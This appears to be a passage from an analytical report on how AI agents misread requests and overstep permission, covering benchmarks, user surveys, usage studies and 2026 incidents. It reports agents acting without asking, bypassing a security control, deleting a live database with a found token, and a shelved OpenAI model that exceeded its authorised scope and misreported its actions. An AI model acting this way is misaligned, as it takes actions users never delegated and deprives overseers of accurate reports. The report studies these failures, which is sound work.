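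A success rate alone can be misleading. DeepSeek V4 had the most safe successes but also the most mistakes, because it acted in 83% of runs and almost never asked questions.

In each of the five combinations, agents crossed at least one boundary in between 55.8% and 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. This is a stress test, so these rates don't predict how often such accidents happen at work. Most of the requests are deliberately vague, and a real workplace offers other clues and often a person who must approve the action. The two smaller models are also much less capable than the strongest current ones.

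### When the user can answer

Unlike AM-Bench and UnderSpecBench, *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a simulated user who can answer their questions. Its 516 tasks involve nine imitation apps for uses such as shopping, email and music. In some tasks, the request fits several courses of action, as when a user wants to return "the shirt I bought last week" but bought two. In others, the request turns out to be impossible, or the user has asked the agent to check first under certain conditions. The remaining 210 tasks combine these problems.

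The simulated user knew only the answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise told the agent to work it out. To succeed, an agent had to complete the task and ask every necessary question. Although the agents were instructed to ask for help and not to make assumptions, the best combination, which used Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded in only 48.6% of tasks.

Chen and colleagues then ran GPT-5.5 with the same information withheld, available on request or supplied at the start.

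| Type of task | Withheld | Available on request | Supplied at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several possible readings | 24.5% | 38.2% | 83.3% |
| Impossible as stated | 8.8% | 61.8% | 80.4% |
| User wants to confirm | 22.6% | 58.8% | 76.5% |
| Combined problems | 4.3% | 25.7% | 75.2% |
| All tasks | 12.8% | 41.8% | 78.1% |

Agents that could ask questions recovered about 44% of the performance lost to missing information overall, but only 23% when the request had several readings. These figures slightly understate the benefit of asking, because a lucky guess counts as a failure only in the middle column. They still suggest that AM-Bench's estimates, which treat an answered question as equal to full information, are too optimistic.

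Agents failed partly because they didn't always notice that they needed to ask a question. GPT-5.5 asked 80% of the necessary questions when a task was impossible but 51% when it could be interpreted in several ways. An impossible action often produces an error message, such as a notice that an email address doesn't exist, while misreading a request and returning the wrong shirt produces none. Some agents also lost track of the original requirements after receiving a correct answer, or matched an answer to the wrong question.

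AppWorld-UL also compared two simple harnesses. In one, the model writes short programs that operate the apps, and in the other it calls one function at a time. With Claude Opus 4.7, the program-writing harness succeeded in 48.6% of tasks and the function-calling harness in 27.3%. The gap in asking was smaller, with the model asking 69% of the necessary questions in the first harness and 60% in the second. Much of the difference in success may therefore come from operating the apps. Settling this would require testing both harnesses with the answers supplied at the start, but Chen and colleagues did so only for the program-writing one.

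### Where the tests agree

All three tests of unclear requests found that agents often go ahead when they should ask. Similar things prompted questions in all three. In AM-Bench, agents asked in 31.8% of runs when the goal was missing and 4.9% when the constraints were missing. In UnderSpecBench, they asked more as it became less clear which object the user meant, but hardly more when a mistake could do greater damage. An agent that finds three old branches when the user mentioned only one has an obvious question to ask, but nothing it sees points to a rule that nobody mentioned.

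Agents did much better with rules they had been given. In AM-Bench, they kept the constraints in 98.7% of runs with full information. In AppWorld-UL, where some users had said when to check with them, the program-writing agents asked roughly three-quarters of the necessary confirmation questions. The manager would therefore probably do better to say "Ask me before you delete anything permanently" than to trust the agent to recognise a risky deletion, though the agent might still fail to ask.

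The evidence on architecture is less encouraging. In AM-Bench and Harness-Bench, the best harness depended on the model. UnderSpecBench found that a harness could make an agent ask questions three times as often without reducing its mistakes. None of these tests switched a single module on and off. *Ask or Assume?* came closer by moving the search for missing information to a separate agent, but its tasks did not test whether the system respected unstated limits.

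## What deployment shows

The controlled tests of unclear requests were deliberately difficult, so the manager can't use their failure rates to estimate how often an agent will misread him in an ordinary week. Most of the available evidence about ordinary use comes from users' complaints, developers' usage records and accident reports.

### Complaints on Reddit

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities that discuss AI tools, covering January 2025 to June 2026. The researchers, from Microsoft and Georgia Tech, were looking for cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way its user did not expect. They left out outages and simple inability, such as failing to solve a programming problem. They first drew up a list of 23 kinds of failure, then had a language model search the whole collection for them. It found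 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. Five of the 23 kinds bear most directly on intent and permission:

| What the agent did | Reports | Share of all reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected or agreed course | 763 | 11.5% |
| Did work outside the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential action without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 81 | 1.2% |

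The most common complaint of all, at 15.4%, was about agents that kept running without getting anywhere.

The first row can include misreadings, disregarded rules and plain errors alike.

Complaints that a system acted without asking outnumber complaints that it asked needless questions by more than three to one. This fits the controlled tests, but users also have more reason to post about a deleted folder than about an unnecessary question.

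The 4,367 posts are 2.7% of the collection, but this isn't a failure rate either, because the collection also contains success stories, promotions and general grumbling, and few people post about a task that went as expected. The language model also missed some failures. Mittal and colleagues compared its labels with those of two human readers on 95 posts. Its precision averaged 95% across the categories, but it found only 66% of the failures the readers had found.

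### A falling share

Mittal and colleagues group the failures in the first two rows of the table with unwanted plans and failures to adapt a plan when circumstances change, and call them all adherence failures. Between January 2025 and June 2026, adherence failures fell from 31.43% to 20.65% of all reported failures. This drop in share doesn't show that agents became a third less likely to depart from what users wanted.

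Suppose users reported 31 adherence failures and 69 other problems in the first month, then 31 and 119 in the last. The share of adherence failures would fall from 31% to about 21%, even though their number stayed the same. A similar effect may explain part of the real decline, because the share of complaints about wasted time and computing rose over the same period.

A count of adherence failures would not be enough to establish the failure rate per task either, because nobody knows how many tasks users gave their agents. If the count stayed at 31 while the number of tasks tripled, the rate would have fallen by two-thirds. The rate may therefore have fallen more than the share did, or it may have risen.

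Mittal and colleagues suggest that models have become better at following instructions and that users have responded by delegating larger tasks, which offer more opportunities to waste resources. That is plausible, but people may also have stopped posting about a problem that everyone on the forum already knew about.

### What experienced users had seen

In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 people who often delegate work to agents, 45% of them in software engineering. Each participant read short scenarios illustrating five of the 23 kinds of failure and said whether they had experienced anything similar. Between 14 and 17 people answered for each kind.

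Fifteen of 17 people had seen an agent defer to the user's opinion despite contrary evidence, and 11 of 17 had seen one keep running without making progress. Five of 17 had seen an agent bypass a security control, and one of 14 had seen one expose private information. These figures count people who had experienced a failure at least once, so they don't show how often agents fail. Someone who delegates 20 tasks a week could be counted after a single failure in a year, or about one in 1,000 tasks.

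The survey also suggests that the number of complaints on Reddit is a poor guide to how common each kind of failure is. The failures reported most often there were not the ones most participants had experienced, and the two rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.03). Participants' unprompted recall was also unreliable. When asked to describe a failure of their own before seeing any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 described a specific one. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people later asked about it said they had experienced it.

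Participants also expected more serious failures to be harder to notice. Across the 23 kinds of failure, the correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61. Taking a consequential action without asking was both serious and hard to notice, as was misreporting what had been done. If participants are right, complaints will tend to leave out the failures that matter most, just as the manager can't complain about a missing contract until somebody looks for it.

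The researchers also asked participants what they would do differently after a failure. The most common answer was to change the instructions, which made up 36% of longer-term remedies. Participants were more likely to restrict permissions when an agent had exceeded its authority, and to check the work by hand when it had misreported what it did. One participant now reviews every code change instead of trusting the agent's summary. The survey did not measure whether any of these remedies worked.

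### When Claude Code asks and when users interrupt

Developers can see successful tasks as well as failures. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code. Anthropic was measuring its own product, and Claude itself classified the sessions. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading them.

In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more often than users interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more often as tasks became more complex, but the increase was slower. The table gives the five most common reasons for each kind of stop.

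| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather test results or diagnostic information | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
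| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the agent's stops were explicitly to clarify a request, although stopping to offer a choice of approaches can also reveal what the user wants. The largest group of user interruptions includes several kinds of problem. A user who types "no, the other database" may be correcting a misreading, adding a fact they hadn't mentioned, or pointing out an ordinary mistake. At least 5% of interruptions involved no misunderstanding, because the user had changed the requirements.

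These records show how often Claude Code asked questions, but not how often it failed to ask when it should have. UnderSpecBench showed that a system can ask often and still make many mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect how often it asks.

People supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. But more experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction.

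Watching an agent work suits programming because a developer can test code and go back to an earlier version. It offers less protection when an action takes effect at once and can't be reversed. Such actions appear to be rare. In a separate sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Claude, Anthropic classified 0.8% as irreversible, which is still about 8,000 actions. A typical example is sending an email to a customer.

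The same study contains some evidence of improvement. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate doubled on the hardest tasks Anthropic's staff gave it, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. One would expect the reverse if the agent had misread more requests. But the staff were also learning to use the tool, Claude classified which sessions had succeeded, and people intervene less when they watch less. The figures cover one unusually skilled workplace and do not separate better understanding of requests from better programming.

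### Who decides, and who succeeds

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions that about 235,000 people ran between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

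This is a sensible way to divide the work if the user cares only about the result, but on the team drive the manager also cares which commands are used. The manager would insist on a command that moves a file to the recycle bin over one that erases it, even though that choice looks like an execution decision.

The study also compared users by how much they seemed to know about the task, which a model rated from the transcript on a five-point scale. A lawyer who had never programmed could count as an expert on a script for checking contracts. "Verified success" means the session appeared to succeed and left firm evidence of it, such as passing tests. "Troubled" sessions showed clear signs that something had gone wrong.

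| | Novices | More knowledgeable users |
|---|---|---|
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success in troubled sessions | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Troubled sessions abandoned | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

The comparison adjusts for the kind of work, its estimated value, its subject, the month and whether the user worked in software. Many successful sessions leave no firm evidence of success, so the low figures for verified success do not mean that most sessions failed.

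One interpretation is that knowledgeable users write clearer requests and notice misreadings sooner. But the measures of expertise and success overlap. The model rated expertise partly by how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. A user who asks for tests will tend to receive a higher expertise rating, and their session is more likely to contain the evidence needed to count as a verified success. The looser measure of success depends less on tests and shows a similar pattern, so the overlap probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

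Anthropic also found that the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% over the seven months. As with the complaints on Reddit, this is a share of a changing total. People used Claude Code more for running software, analysing data and writing documents, so fixing could take up a smaller share even if the code broke as often as before. Success rates rose over the period, both for people in software jobs and for others, but the models, the product, the users and the tasks were all changing too, and the study could not observe whether anyone used the results afterwards.

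### What incident reports record

Unlike records of typical usage, incident reports cover sessions that went badly enough for somebody to publicise them. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classified 695 incidents from two public collections, covering 2016 to 2026, into 12 kinds of failure. One incident could involve several kinds. They also separated incidents where the user took part in each contribution the system made (low autonomy) from those where the system took the lead (high autonomy).

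Their definition of an agent is broad and includes low-autonomy cases, such as an image generator that lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot. The table shows four of the 12 kinds, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

| Failure | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| The system went beyond what the user thought they had delegated | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
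| Nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or people | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| The problem was visible, but too late to stop | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| Nobody could undo or properly correct the harm | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |

Going beyond the delegated task was the most common of the 12, and its share was the same in both groups. The groups differ most clearly in the third row, since a system that takes the lead may finish a consequential action before its user can react.

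These percentages cover only incidents that journalists and users chose to report, so Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from them about how common each failure is. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are also recent, so the comparison is partly between older and newer systems.

Wang and colleagues argue that the way people deploy a model often shapes a failure more than the model's ability does. In 2025, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs nearby. It bought a dozen for about $31. If Operator had only been able to report what it found, the same misreading would have produced a list of shops. The argument is convincing for purchases, because an agent without permission to buy cannot do so, however it interprets the request. It is weaker for the 12 kinds of failure as a whole, because no incident report shows what would have happened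 if the model had been deployed differently.

### Four accidents from 2026

Incidents that headlines describe as agents that "went rogue" have several different causes. The four cases below are among the better documented, though the evidence for them varies widely.

| Accident | What the user had asked for | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion of PocketOS's database | Routine work on a test system | Action outside the task, with a permission that was too broad |
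| Deletion of 48,218 working files | Repairs to copies, leaving the originals alone | Faulty execution of a clear instruction |
| Loss of about 15 years of family photographs | A tidy computer desktop | Misreading of the request, or faulty execution |
| Removal of a gym member from a waiting list | Help that involved the gym's booking system | Action outside the task that harmed a third party |

PocketOS makes software for car-rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a coding agent working on the company's test system deleted its live database and backups at Railway, the company that hosted them. The agent was working in the programming tool Cursor and reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody had asked it to touch the live system. Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's blog, confirms that the agent found an access token stored on the user's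 machine and used it to delete the live data. The token had been issued for managing web domains, but it also allowed deletions.

The deletion took about nine seconds, Wang and colleagues report, so a user watching the agent would have had almost no chance to interrupt it. Railway later recovered the data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, customers who deleted data through Railway's website already had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but deletions through its programming interface, which the agent used, took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to both. The delay gives users time to undo a deletion without first working out whether a misread request, an overstep or a faulty script caused it.

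The loss of the 48,218 files was a different kind of accident. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a developer had asked Claude Code to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the 11 repair jobs went smoothly. In the last, the agent had to clear out an old test folder that contained 614 "junctions", which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to another location, in this case the developer's live files. The clean-up followed the junctions and deleted about 55,550 files in under two minutes, only about 7,300 of which were meant to be deleted. It also destroyed the stored file history that the developer could have used to restore the rest.

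This account comes from one user's Reddit post, which has since disappeared. If it is accurate, the instruction was clear and the agent was trying to follow it. A clarifying question would probably not have helped, because the developer would have said yes to "May I clear out the old test folder?" Making the live files read-only during the repairs would have protected them, and a backup on another computer would have limited the loss.

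The case of the photographs is harder to classify. A user asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, to organise his wife's desktop, and a folder of family photographs disappeared. Wang and colleagues treat this as a case where the agent misread an ordinary request, and the user could have caught the error if he had been able to see which files it was removing. But a mistake in moving files could have had the same result, and the deletion is only alleged in the incident record.

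In the gym case, an agent testing what it could do in a booking system reportedly removed another member from a waiting list and then could not restore their place. Showing the user a plan might have prevented this, but only if the plan had included a warning that testing the system could change other people's bookings. The member who lost their place had never dealt with the agent and could not have objected beforehand.

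Another possible cause, in the case of Summer Yue's inbox, is that the harness dropped an instruction from the agent's context. Better interpretation of requests would therefore address only some of these accidents. Four or five cases are too few to show what proportion, and the cases that reach the news are probably the more dramatic ones. Incident databases miss accidents that users quietly fix themselves, such as when a manager restores a deleted folder from the recycle bin.

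### A model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI had designed the model to handle more complex tasks with less human help, in both ChatGPT and Codex. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back in internal tests. In some tests, it also did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

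Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. But it could keep pursuing a task without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools or services when that was unsafe. Jain said it is still hard to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles.

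A technical problem and a limit that somebody set on purpose may look alike to an agent. When a server rejects a file, the agent should probably try again if the cause is a technical problem, but it should stop if the IT department has locked the folder. Training that rewards an agent for finishing tasks may encourage it to get past both kinds of obstacle.

AuthorizationBench showed that finishing a task is a poor predictor of staying within scope, and the Astra case suggests that a new version of a model can get better at finishing tasks but worse at staying within scope. The manager should therefore not assume that an upgrade will stay within his limits as well as the old version did. The evidence from Astra is thin, however, because the press reports give no failure rates and the tests were OpenAI's own. OpenAI plans to investigate the cause and keep refining the model, but Mediafax's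 *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, which relays a Reuters report, says the company gave no new release date.

### Comparing designs in real use

None of these records can show whether a modular design misunderstands people less often than a single agent does. The Reddit study groups failures by type, and the incident study groups them by the user's involvement. Anthropic's two studies follow a product whose model and harness both changed, so any improvement could have come from either.

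Wang and colleagues propose tests that keep the model and task the same, vary how people deploy the agent, and check whether the user could have seen, stopped and undone each failure. Experiments such as AM-Bench already vary the harness in this way, but nobody answers the agent's questions. In real use, a company could randomly assign each request to one of two systems that use the same model, only one of which has a separate module for interpreting requests.

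Such an experiment would need many requests, because serious misreadings are presumably uncommon. Suppose the ordinary system misreads 4% of requests and the modular one 3%. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of requests each system must handle is roughly:

7.85 × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.04 − 0.03)² ≈ 5,300

That makes about 10,600 requests in total, which would take an office with 50 requests a week about four years. If reviewers noticed only half of the misreadings, the observed rates would be 2% and 1.5%, and the experiment would need about twice as many requests. A developer with hundreds of thousands of sessions could finish much sooner, but would again be measuring its own product.
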